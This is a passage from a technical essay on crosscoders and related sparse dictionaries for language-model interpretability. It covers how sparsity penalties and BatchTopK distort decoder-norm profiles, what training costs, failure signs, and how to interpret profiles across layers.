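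With $\lambda = 0$, both formulas give $\|E[f a_\ell]\| / E[f^2]$, the latent's least-squares strength at that layer. At every layer, the summed norm subtracts the same amount from this strength, with a minimum of zero, while the joint norm multiplies it by the same factor.

For a latent whose activation is always 0 or 1, $E[f]$ and $E[f^2]$ both equal the fraction of tokens on which it fires. This fraction cancels, so the summed-norm penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ however often the latent fires. Here is the result for six layers with $\lambda = 0.4$.

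| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Summed norm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Summed norm, rescaled | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Joint norm | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Joint norm, rescaled | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The summed norm removes layer 1 from the profile and makes the peak at layer 4 look sharper than it is. After rescaling, layer 2 falls from its true share of 0.3 to 0.125. The joint norm shortens every vector by about 13%, but this doesn't show after rescaling.

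Layer 1 drops out under the summed norm because writing there would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. A vector of length 0.1 would remove 0.01 of squared error each time the latent fires, but add $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ to the penalty. A shorter vector does no better, since one of length $n$ removes less than $0.2n$ of error and adds $0.4n$ to the penalty. Under the joint norm, if the latent writes to the other five layers at their true strengths, its norm is 1.5, and adding the same vector of length 0.1 at layer 1 raises this to 1.5033. The penalty then rises by only about 0.0013, while the error still falls by 0.01.

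Minder and colleagues explain the difference through gradients. The summed norm's gradient has the same magnitude for every decoder vector, however short the vector is. The joint norm's gradient for a vector is proportional to that vector's share of the total, so it shrinks as the vector does. They note that the summed norm therefore drives the smaller of two norms to zero much faster than the joint norm does.

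Statisticians call the summed norm a group lasso, a penalty on the lengths of groups of coefficients that sets whole groups to zero. Here, each layer's decoder vector for a latent is one group. The joint norm puts all layers into a single group, so it either keeps the latent at every layer where it has any strength or removes it altogether. In the six-layer example, doubling $\lambda$ to 0.8 leaves the summed-norm latent in only three layers, with strengths of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The joint-norm latent stays in all six layers until $\lambda$ reaches about 3, then disappears from all of them at once.

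Under the summed norm, the number of layers in a profile therefore depends partly on $\lambda$. The same features could look more or less local in two crosscoders trained on the same model with different coefficients. The number also depends on the scale of each layer's activations. If one layer's activations were ten times as large as another's, a fixed deduction would hardly affect the first layer but might remove the second from the profile. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer separately before training so that every layer contributed comparably to the loss, which also makes the deduction comparable across layers.

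Setting weak layers to zero can be useful because it removes some false norms. In the earlier example of a latent for French cooking, an acausal crosscoder gave the latent a false norm of 0.59 at layer 2, or 0.07 if another latent already represented most occurrences of "France". With $\lambda = 0.4$, the summed norm reduces 0.59 to about 0.39 and 0.07 to zero. But it removes weak features as well as weak correlations, and a norm of zero doesn't show which was removed. The joint norm keeps both in proportion to the rest of the profile.

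In this simple setting, we can partly undo the deduction by adding 0.2 back to each non-zero norm in the table, which recovers the true strengths at layers 2 to 6. The norm at layer 1 is zero, so we know only that the true strength there is at most 0.2. For a latent with varying activations, the amount to add is $\lambda E[f] / (2E[f^2])$.

Real training departs from these assumptions. If the crosscoder has a free bias, as most do, the formula needs the covariance of $f$ and $a_\ell$ in place of $E[f a_\ell]$, and the variance of $f$ in place of $E[f^2]$. This changes little for a rare latent. Other latents have a larger effect. When one of them takes over part of the feature at layer 2, less of it remains in $a_2$, so the first latent's norm there falls for a reason the deduction doesn't cover. The encoder also changes during training, and a latent that stops writing to a layer tends to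 fire less on tokens where only that layer carries the feature. The formula is therefore best used as a guide to the direction of the bias. Minder and colleagues found the predicted zeros in real model-diffing crosscoders, where the penalty had removed latents from a model that still represented the feature.

### BatchTopK in place of a penalty

Many recent crosscoders use BatchTopK instead of penalising decoder norms. *Priors in Time* (2025) defines BatchTopK as a rule that keeps the average number of active latents per input at $K$, though an individual input may have more or fewer.

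The rule still needs a way to compare latents with one another, and decoder norms come back in here. Minder and colleagues score latent $i$ on input $x$ by

$$v_i(x) = f_i(x) \sum_\ell n_{i,\ell},$$

again with models in place of layers. In a batch of $B$ inputs, they keep the $BK$ highest scores and set the other activations to zero. Outside training there may be no batch to compare with, so they use a fixed threshold, estimated from the lowest scores that survived in training batches.

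The summed-norm penalty penalises this same quantity, but here a larger value favours the latent. A latent with norm $n$ in 18 layers scores 18 times as high as one with the same activation and norm $n$ in a single layer. If the score used the joint norm, it would be 4.24 times as high. Minder and colleagues also tried the joint norm and found no more latents truly specific to the chat model than with the summed norm.

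With BatchTopK, only reconstruction error affects a latent's decoder norms once the latent has been selected. In the six-layer example, BatchTopK would give the true strengths, including the 0.1 at layer 1. It would also keep the cooking latent's false norm of 0.07, because that vector slightly reduces the error and its norm isn't penalised. BatchTopK therefore avoids the shrinkage caused by the summed-norm penalty, but weak correlations can still produce small norms, so a small norm in a BatchTopK profile is poor evidence that the feature is present at that layer.

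BatchTopK also favors latents that are useful in many models or layers. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because each latent takes up one slot. The effect grows with the number of layers, so a latent that reduces the error by only 0.1 in each of 18 layers, 1.8 in total, would beat one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single layer.

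To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues let each model select its own active latents, using only the norm in that model. This produced more latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model, but the added latents showed more decoupling, and the number that passed their specificity tests did not rise. They conclude that the bias towards sharing helps prevent latents from falsely appearing exclusive to one model. In a study of layers, however, the same bias could make features look more widespread than they are.

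The standard crosscoders that *fmxcoders* examines are trained in this way. They have 16,384 latents, of which an average of 64 are active per token, and their loss consists only of reconstruction error. The loss has one term per layer, and each layer's decoder vectors appear only in that layer's term. *fmxcoders* concludes that nothing in the objective pushes a latent to represent the same feature at different layers. Only the shared activation ties a latent's decoder vectors together. Evenly spread norms in such a crosscoder therefore don't show that features span layers despite a penalty on breadth, because the loss has no such penalty.

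Several crosscoder projects have nevertheless moved to BatchTopK because of Minder and colleagues' results. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning, cites both shrinkage and decoupling as reasons. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) calls the summed-norm penalty a workable alternative but reports that a hard limit keeps the number of active latents more stable when the models' activations differ in scale. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares how models represent different languages and periods, uses BatchTopK because a penalty can shrink a feature unevenly and make a shared feature look specific. It warns that norms may still overstate specificity if training splits one shared mechanism among several latents.

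All three compare models, languages or periods, so the main danger is that a shared feature looks exclusive to one of them. BatchTopK reduces this danger. The choice is less clear for a crosscoder that covers many layers of one model, where a feature that appears to span many layers but doesn't is at least as much of a problem.

### When extra layers are nearly free

In a cross-layer transcoder, cheap writing to extra layers can change the explanation of how a model computes something. Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs with a version of the joint norm:

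$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, f_i(x) \sqrt{\sum_\ell n_{i,\ell}^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1, so a weakly active latent pays roughly in proportion to its size, while a strongly active one pays a nearly fixed fee.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that having an already active latent write to later layers adds almost nothing to such a penalty, while activating another latent at a later layer adds far more. So if a model computes A, then B from A, then C from B, the CLT with the lowest penalty may have the latents for A write C directly and leave out the step from B to C.

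The work tests this on a small network built by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the parts needed for the two XORs, and the second combines them. With enough latents and a strong enough penalty, the CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its eight working latents, all at the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. Transcoders that each cover one layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they used second-layer latents.

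The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas single-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers across layers. This fits the argument, though it doesn't show that the CLT skipped any particular step.

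TopK rules penalize extra layers even less, because they count only active latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets one limit on the number of active latents per token across all layers of a CLT, and selects latents by a score equal to activation times joint norm. A latent that reads the first of 12 layers can write to all 12. If its decoder norm is the same at each layer, its score is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times that of a last-layer latent with the same activation and per-layer norm. Extra decoder vectors therefore carry no penalty and make a latent more likely to be selected.

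Replacing the joint norm with the summed norm makes merging neutral, but it may not help much in practice. One reader of the unfaithful-circuits work tried this with CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models, and reported in a comment that the distribution of active latents over layers changed little. The reader also found that the decoder norms became more varied, which made $c$ harder to set.

The tanh may be the reason. Suppose a feature has the same norm at two layers, with $c f n = 1$ at each. Two separate latents have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$. One merged latent has a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ with the joint norm and $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ with the summed norm. Merging reduces the penalty by more than a third with either norm. The summed norm is neutral only while the penalty grows in proportion to it, and tanh grows more slowly than that.

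## Training cost and performance of each design

Each layer that a latent may read from or write to needs its own vector of weights, so a crosscoder over many layers has many weights to train. This is true even though a sparsity rule can add almost nothing to the loss when a latent uses an extra layer. The main evidence on whether the extra training is worthwhile still comes from experiments that Lindsey and colleagues ran in 2024, since later projects have mostly trained one design without testing it against the others.

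### The 18-layer comparison

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer of an 18-layer model. For comparison, they trained 18 SAEs, one per layer, with the same fixed penalty coefficient. They varied the number of training steps and the dictionary size (the number of latents) to find the best size for each compute budget, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). They measured performance by the summed-norm loss on evaluation data.

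The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs when both had the same total number of latents, but a higher loss when both used the same training compute. At large budgets, it needed about twice as many training FLOPs to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

Both results can hold because a crosscoder latent has many more weights than an SAE latent. If 18,000 latents are divided among 18 SAEs, each layer gets 1,000, while a crosscoder with 18,000 latents lets every layer use all of them. The crosscoder also has 18 times as many weights, so a comparison at equal total latents favors the crosscoder. If the SAEs get the same compute per training step, each can have 18,000 latents, for a total of 324,000.

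To be as compute-efficient as SAEs, a crosscoder would therefore need each of its latents to replace 18 SAE latents. It fell short by a factor of two, which suggests that each latent replaced about nine. This rough estimate assumes that both methods trained on the same number of tokens and that the whole difference in compute went into dictionary size.

Lindsey and colleagues take the lower loss at an equal number of latents as a sign that layers share a lot of linearly correlated structure. That seems right, but we can't tell from a lower loss whether features persist across layers or form jointly across them.

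### Two ways of counting sparsity

Counting active latents instead of using the training loss changes the result again. Lindsey and colleagues also plotted squared error against L0 for the whole model, adding up the active latents of all 18 SAEs but counting each active crosscoder latent only once. They describe the crosscoder's advantage by this measure as dramatic.

Suppose a token has 30 features, each present in every layer. Ideal SAEs would use 30 latents at each layer, while an ideal crosscoder would use 30 in total.

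| | 18 SAEs | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, whole model | 540 | 30 |
| Active (latent, layer) pairs | 540 | 540 |
| Latents needed at any one layer | 30 | 30 |

The summed-norm penalty depends on the number of pairs, so it is the same for both dictionaries, whereas L0 for the whole model directly reflects the reduction in active features.

The appropriate count depends on the question. In this example, the crosscoder gives no shorter description of layer 9 and takes more compute to train, but it shortens the list of everything active in the model on a given token from 540 items to 30.

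A low L0 does hide some complexity, because each active latent has up to 18 decoder vectors and may even represent different properties at different layers. It shows that few latents are active, but whether each one represents a single feature needs separate evidence. On the other hand, Lindsey and colleagues chose the dictionaries in this comparison by their training loss, which used the summed norm. They report that the joint norm gives a better tradeoff between error and L0, so the crosscoder's advantage could have been larger with that norm.

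### What a latent costs

Most of these differences in training compute come from the number of weights. Let $d$ be the width of the residual stream. An SAE latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so it has $2d$ weights. An acausal latent over 18 layers has 18 of each, so it has $36d$ weights. A weakly causal latent has one encoder vector, plus a decoder vector for the layer it reads and for each later layer. It therefore has 18 decoder vectors if it reads layer 1 and one if it reads layer 18. If the latents are spread evenly over the encoder layers, they average 9.5 decoder vectors each, or $10.5d$ weights including the encoder vector.

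| | SAEs | Acausal crosscoder | Weakly causal crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for $F$ latents in total | $2Fd$ | $36Fd$ | $10.5Fd$ |
| Share of weights in the decoder | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Latents for $36Fd$ weights | $18F$ | $F$ | $3.4F$ |

These counts leave out biases, which are few. In a straightforward implementation, training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, two for computing the output and four for computing the gradients. Training compute per token is therefore proportional to the number of weights.

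The file sizes of published crosscoders match the acausal formula. Neel Nanda's *crosscoders-gpt2-small*, released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains crosscoders for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 wide. With 16,384 latents, reading and writing 12 layers takes $2 \times 12 \times 768 \times 16{,}384$ weights, or about 302 million. At four bytes each, these take up 1.21 GB, which is the size of the file. The files with 64k latents are four times as large, at 4.83 GB. A weakly causal crosscoder with 16,384 latents over the same layers would need about 0.38 GB.

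### The weakly causal result

Lindsey and colleagues' weakly causal crosscoder used training FLOPs slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder and slightly less efficiently than the SAEs. However, it needed more latents, and for a given dictionary size, its performance lagged behind the acausal crosscoder's by a factor of 3 to 4.

This factor is close to the 3.4 in the table, the number of weakly causal latents that have as many weights as one acausal latent. So the two designs may perform about equally well per weight and differ mainly in how they divide the weights into latents. I infer this from the arithmetic, and Lindsey and colleagues don't offer it as an explanation. The match could be a coincidence, and the drawbacks of a one-layer encoder, which are unrelated to the number of weights, could also produce a performance gap.

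The arithmetic does make a prediction that someone could test. Over $L$ layers, an acausal latent has $2Ld$ weights and a weakly causal one has $(L+3)d/2$ on average, so the ratio is

$$\frac{4L}{L+3}.$$

An acausal crosscoder has 3.4 times as many weights per feature as a weakly causal one when both cover 18 layers, and 2.3 times as many when they cover four. If performance depends on the total number of weights, a weakly causal crosscoder on four layers should need a dictionary a little more than twice as large to match an acausal one. If it still needs one 3 to 4 times as large, or if the ratio grows when the covered layers are far apart, the restriction on the encoder is the more likely reason.

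### Windows of neighbouring layers

Windowed crosscoders might keep some of the benefit with fewer weights. With a window of $K$ layers, $F$ latents need about $2KFd$ weights, so a six-layer window needs a third as many as a window covering all 18 layers. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that a moderate window would capture most of the benefit. If nearly all shared structure extended over five or six layers, for instance, the loss would fall quickly up to that width and then level off.

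The loss changed fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer (separate SAEs) to all of them (the acausal crosscoder), and no window size stood out. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller acausal one trained with the same compute, so limiting the window had no advantage over using a smaller dictionary.

They consider this consistent with their decoder-norm plots, in which features extend over very different numbers of layers. But it is weak evidence for features that span many layers, because widening the window also gives every latent more weights, which might keep improving the loss even if few features extended over the whole model.

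### Skipping inactive latents

The FLOP comparisons assume that the decoder multiplies every latent's decoder vectors by its activation, even when the activation is zero. Sparse kernels, GPU routines that Gao and colleagues developed for SAEs, skip the multiplications by zero. They save little computation in the encoder, which has to compute a value for every latent to determine which ones are active.

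Lindsey and colleagues say in a note that this would help weakly causal crosscoders disproportionately, possibly enough that they would take less compute than per-layer SAEs. Going by weight counts, if decoding took no compute, an SAE or an acausal crosscoder would need half as much compute in total, because half of its weights are in the encoder. The compute for a weakly causal crosscoder over 18 layers would fall from $10.5Fd$ to $Fd$.

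By the rough figures above, matching the loss of an acausal crosscoder with $F$ latents takes about $9F$ SAE latents or $3F$ to $4F$ weakly causal ones. Counting only the encoder, the compute is then $18Fd$ for the acausal crosscoder, $9Fd$ for the SAEs and $3Fd$ to $4Fd$ for the weakly causal crosscoder. Real savings will be smaller than these limits, and the weights take up memory whether or not a token uses them.

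In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google (2025) released weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, an open family of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If each layer has its own group of latents and each group writes to all later layers, FLOPs and weights both grow with the square of the number of layers. Sparse kernels made the growth in FLOPs approximately linear but didn't reduce the number of weights, so they had to split the decoder across many devices. Even so, each crosscoder covers only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, with between 64,000 and about a million latents.

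The best figures for time saved in practice come from a cross-layer transcoder, whose decoder has the same shape. *Cross-Layer TopK* trained one on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base using 128 GPUs. Sparse decoding cut the time for a training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. About 95% of this transcoder's weights are in the decoder, so eliminating the decoder's arithmetic would have reduced the total arithmetic by a factor of about 20, but a step also includes memory access and communication between GPUs. More than two-thirds of the time saved came from rearranging how the GPUs share the work, before kernels that skip zeros were introduced.

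### Comparisons since 2024

No paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare acausal and weakly causal crosscoders trained on the same layers of the same model. McDougall and colleagues release only weakly causal crosscoders, while *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* and *fmxcoders* use acausal ones. The factor of 3 to 4 therefore rests on a single preliminary experiment with one model.

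Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They reimplemented crosscoders, CLTs and several kinds of SAE in one codebase and trained them on the same billion tokens for each of eight language models. They also matched the number of active latents, to within 5% for the CLT. But their crosscoders and CLTs differ in what they reconstruct as well as in which layers they read, so a difference in results couldn't be attributed to the mask. The CLT also has more weights because of its many decoders.

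Crosscoders score worse than SAEs in other studies. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), a crosscoder has a normalised squared error of about 0.35 at a fixed number of active latents. The error is about 0.18 for RouteSAE, the paper's own multi-layer design, and slightly lower for a single-layer TopK SAE. The paper warns that errors are not directly comparable between methods with different inputs, because activations from several layers are harder to reconstruct than those from one. *fmxcoders* instead measures how well latents predict known properties of the text, and standard crosscoders also do worse than per-layer SAEs on this measure.

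Both papers use the crosscoder as a baseline for a new method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Shi and colleagues mention the same confound in comparisons of transcoders with SAEs, where published rankings disagree. The results are still evidence against assuming that a crosscoder's more compact description comes with better latents. Lindsey and colleagues reported only an impression that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents.

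### Training one in practice

The first practical step is to normalise each layer's activations separately. McDougall and colleagues report that raw activation norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, the same relative error there contributes 100 times as much to the squared-error loss, and the crosscoder will use its latents mainly to reconstruct that layer. McDougall and colleagues divide each layer's activations by a constant so that their mean squared norm is 1, then rescale the trained weights so that users can feed in raw activations. This rescaling changes the decoder norms, so anyone who compares norms between layers has to know whether their weights have been rescaled.

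Single outlier tokens can also destabilise training, so *Cross-Layer TopK* discards any token whose activation norm at any layer is more than 20 times the batch average. Nearly all the discarded tokens are the first token of a text.

Crosscoders over many layers are also sensitive to the initial length of their decoder vectors. One open crosscoder for a pair of Gemma 2 models used a length of 0.08, but a good value depends on how many layers a latent writes to. *Cross-Layer TopK* handles this by drawing every decoder weight at random between $-1/\sqrt{dL}$ and $1/\sqrt{dL}$. The typical squared weight is then $1/(3dL)$, so a decoder vector with $d$ weights has a length of about

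$$\sqrt{d \cdot \frac{1}{3dL}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3L}}.$$

With $L = 36$ layers, a latent's initial decoder norm at each layer is $1/\sqrt{3L} \approx 0.096$. A latent that writes to all the layers has a joint norm of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, regardless of the number of layers. Without the factor $L$, the joint norm would grow with the square root of the number of layers, and so would the penalty and the initial reconstruction.

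It also helps to introduce sparsity gradually. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which trains crosscoders on several checkpoints of one model instead of several layers, raises the penalty coefficient from zero to 2 over the first 5% of training. McDougall and colleagues raise theirs over 50,000 steps. *Cross-Layer TopK* has no penalty coefficient, so it starts with 3,600 active latents per token and reduces that number to 360 over the first quarter of training.

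McDougall and colleagues save time by starting their multi-layer dictionaries from SAEs they have already trained. Simply joining the SAEs produced several latents for roughly the same concept at different layers, so they now go through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest. Each time they pick a latent, they exclude the most similar latent in each later SAE, as measured by the dot product between the early latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. Training then starts with a high target L0, which falls over 50,000 steps.

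At the end of training, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary needs to learn. Training may instead have stayed near its starting point because it began there, and would have found different latents from a random start. Comparing the two kinds of start at the same final loss would help decide between these explanations.

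None of these designs requires a large cluster to train if the model is small. The standard crosscoders in *fmxcoders* cover eight layers and are trained on 300 to 500 million tokens. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, training takes about 6 hours on a single A100 GPU to compare two checkpoints and about 12 hours for three.

Researchers studying how features change during fine-tuning used an even smaller model, TinyStories Instruct 33M, which has four layers and writes simple children's stories. They trained acausal crosscoders on five points in its residual stream, after the embedding and after each layer. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. The crosscoders had 3,072 latents, of which 14 to 17 were active on an average token, and they left 13% to 21% of the variance unexplained. Halving the number of latents gave very similar results. Someone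 testing how masks and penalties affect decoder norms could do dozens of runs on a model this size for every run on a large one.

### Signs of a bad run

Bad settings often show first as dead latents, which never fire or have stopped firing. In the TinyStories crosscoders, less than 2% of latents were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* found about 3% in its TopK transcoders but 41% in a transcoder that used JumpReLU with a penalty, where many latents died if sparsity increased too fast. With 41% of its latents dead, a dictionary is effectively much smaller. Since a shortage of latents favours broad ones, this could also make features look more widespread than they would in a run with fewer dead latents. One remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave, which gives the dead ones a gradient to learn from.

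The number of active latents can also miss its target. The same JumpReLU transcoder had a target of 360 latents per token but ended with 452, because its penalty fades as L0 approaches the target. BatchTopK misses its target after training, when a fixed threshold for each latent replaces the selection within a batch. In one BatchTopK transcoder, this change lowered average L0 from 360 to 289 and raised unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0%. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to thresholds that are too high, especially for rare latents, because each threshold is estimated only from batches in which its latent fired. L0 and error therefore need to be measured on new text with the thresholds in place.

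Averages over layers can hide a layer that the dictionary reconstructs badly. When *Cross-Layer TopK* allowed every layer the same number of latents, unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. In the TinyStories crosscoders, the last layer had the most unexplained variance, 3.5 to 4.5 times as much as the first. A decoder norm at a badly reconstructed layer is less reliable, because much of what that layer represents is missing from the dictionary.

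Reconstruction error can mislead even within one layer, because it weights each part of the activation vector by its size, not by how much it affects the model's predictions. In the TinyStories model, replacing one coordinate of the residual stream with its average harmed predictions 30 times as much as replacing a typical one. A dictionary could get that coordinate wrong and still have a low error. The usual check is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. The TinyStories crosscoders did reasonably well on this check. At every layer, their reconstructions recovered more than 80% of the performance that the model loses when that layer's activations are set to zero.

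## Computing and reading a decoder-norm profile

A decoder-norm profile can be computed from a trained crosscoder's weights alone, without running the language model. Interpreting the profile is harder, because the units of the activations, the sparsity penalty and the mask all affect its shape.

### From decoder weights to summary numbers

For latent $i$, take the decoder norm $n_{i,\ell}$ at each covered layer and put all layers in the same units. Then divide by the largest norm:

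$$p_{i,\ell} = \frac{n_{i,\ell}}{\max_m n_{i,m}}.$$

The absolute norms of two latents aren't comparable, because a latent can have longer decoder vectors and proportionally smaller activations. The division removes this arbitrary scale, but it also makes a latent that contributes almost nothing look as strong as an important one. To tell them apart, one can also record the average contribution $E[f_i]\,n_{i,\ell}$ at the peak layer.

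Three numbers summarise a profile reasonably well. The peak layer is the one where $p_{i,\ell} = 1$. The width at half height is the distance, in layers, over which the profile around the peak stays at 0.5 or more, with straight lines drawn between neighbouring layers. The third number, which *fmxcoders* calls norm coherence, is the sum of a latent's norms divided by the largest:

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell n_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell n_{i,\ell}} = \sum_\ell p_{i,\ell}.$$

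It ranges from 1, when a latent writes to a single layer, to the number of covered layers, when all its norms are equal.

Here are the summaries for the six-layer latent from the discussion of penalties, before and after the summed-norm penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each norm.

| | Norms at layers 1 to 6 | Peak layer | Width at half height | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
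| Summed norm, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Summed norm, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The peak stays at layer 4, but the other two numbers fall by more than a third even though the model has not changed. It is therefore safer to compare peak layers than widths between crosscoders with different penalties.

Norm coherence doesn't depend on the order of the layers. A latent with equal norms at layers 1 and 6 and zero elsewhere scores 2, the same as one with equal norms at layers 3 and 4 and zero elsewhere. Norm coherence also can't distinguish a narrow plateau from a single peak with low norms at the other layers. Three layers at full strength give 3, and so does one layer at full strength with the other five at 0.4. The width at half height separates these last two cases, but it misses a second peak. It's worth plotting at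 least a random sample of profiles before relying on averages.

The number and spacing of the covered layers also affect the profile. *fmxcoders* reports an average norm coherence above 7 for eight layers of the open model Pythia-410M, which means that the norms at the other seven layers average at least 86% of the peak. Those eight layers are consecutive and lie in the middle of a 24-layer model, so a feature that rises and falls over 20 layers could look almost flat across them.

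Some researchers instead count the layers where a feature's decoder norm exceeds a threshold. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) applies the same method to training snapshots, using crosscoders that cover 32 snapshots of a model at one fixed layer. It defines a feature's lifetime as the number of snapshots where its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and finds that most features that emerge during training persist for more than 60% of the snapshots. The threshold excludes near-zero norms, but the count depends on its value. In the six-layer example, four layers exceed 0.3 in the true profile and three in the rescaled profile for $\lambda = 0.4$.

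### Raw and normalised units

Suppose one layer writes a vector of length 2 into the residual stream and no later layer alters it. The stream's typical norm is 10 at that layer and 100 at a much later one. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical norm before training reduces the vector's length to 0.2 at the first layer and 0.02 at the later one. The rescaled profile then falls from 1 to 0.1, even though the vector in the stream stayed constant.

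Streams grow with depth, though usually by less than in this example. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 over the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. In these models, a constant vector would fall to 23%, 67% and 23% of its initial normalised strength. If growth by a factor of 4.3 were spread evenly over 12 layers, a vector present at all of them would have a norm coherence of 6.4 instead of 12, and its normalised strength would drop below half height after six layers.

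*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains the growth with a simple model. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the stream has a typical length of $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. The next layer can change the stream's direction substantially only if its output also has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. Deeper layers therefore tend to produce longer outputs, which makes the stream grow faster.

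A raw norm measures how much of the vector is in the stream, while a normalised norm measures its size relative to the rest of the stream. The normalised norm is often closer to what a later layer receives, because transformer layers usually normalise the stream before reading it. Multiplying each norm in a normalised profile by the number that divided that layer's activations converts the profile to raw units. A profile that decays in normalised units but is flat in raw units suggests that the vector persists while the stream grows. If the profile decays in both units, later layers may have removed part of the vector, or other latents may now represent part of the feature.

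The definition of "typical norm" can distort a single layer. Suppose one token in 128 has an activation vector 30 times as long as the others, which all have the same length. The root mean square is then 2.8 times the median. If neighbouring layers have no such outliers, dividing by each layer's root mean square would make a vector that is constant across layers appear to dip to 35% of its usual strength at this layer. Scaling activations by their median norm, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does when it compares two models, would avoid this dip.

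Where a latent's decoder norm peaks depends on the units used for the activations. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studies transformers with four parallel residual streams and assigns each crosscoder latent to the stream where its decoder norm is largest. From layer 4 onward, most latents belong to the same stream. In the deeper layers, that stream also has much longer activation vectors than the others, so in raw units it would tend to have the largest decoder norm even for latents that are equally prominent in all four streams. However, the result also has support from outside the crosscoder, because the model's learned weights for reading from and writing to the streams favour the same stream.

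### What 50 random latents looked like

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the rescaled profiles of 50 randomly chosen latents from their acausal crosscoder on an 18-layer model, a sample they describe as representative. For most latents, the norm peaks at one layer and falls on both sides of it. Sometimes the fall is abrupt, which indicates a localised feature. More often it is gradual, and many latents keep a substantial norm across most or all layers.

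This visual result is the main evidence that crosscoder latents often have broad profiles, but it includes no widths or counts for the whole dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues also had the impression that latents that peak at a given layer resembled those of an SAE trained on that layer. If so, the peak would be a useful guide to the kind of feature.

The method can make a profile look narrower or broader than it is. The summed-norm penalty sharpens peaks, so the underlying profiles may be broader than the plotted ones. Because the norms are in normalised units, part of the decline to the right of a peak may come from the growth of the residual stream. To the left of the peak, look-ahead can add false norm, so a long tail towards the early layers is weaker evidence of gradual formation than it appears.

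Even if the slopes are real, they have several possible explanations. Lindsey and colleagues consider gradual formation consistent with cross-layer superposition, but note that one layer could produce a feature completely and the next could amplify it. They think circuit analysis would be the best way to distinguish between these explanations. Two years later, Shi and colleagues still report both possibilities.

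In their study of training snapshots, Ge and colleagues are more confident about what norms mean. They plot 50 random latents in the same way and argue that a decoder norm directly reflects a feature's strength and presence at a snapshot. They reason that the sparsity penalty pushes the norm towards zero wherever the feature is absent, since a decoder vector there would increase the penalty and interfere with reconstruction. This argument holds if the latent is uncorrelated with everything else at that snapshot. It can fail across layers, as it did with the French cooking latent's false norm at layer 2.

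### Edges that come from the mask

A weakly causal latent that reads layer 7 has a decoder norm of zero at layers 1 to 6, because the mask blocks it from writing there. Its profile starts abruptly at layer 7 even if the model built the feature gradually from layer 4, so the abrupt start isn't evidence of how the model built the feature.

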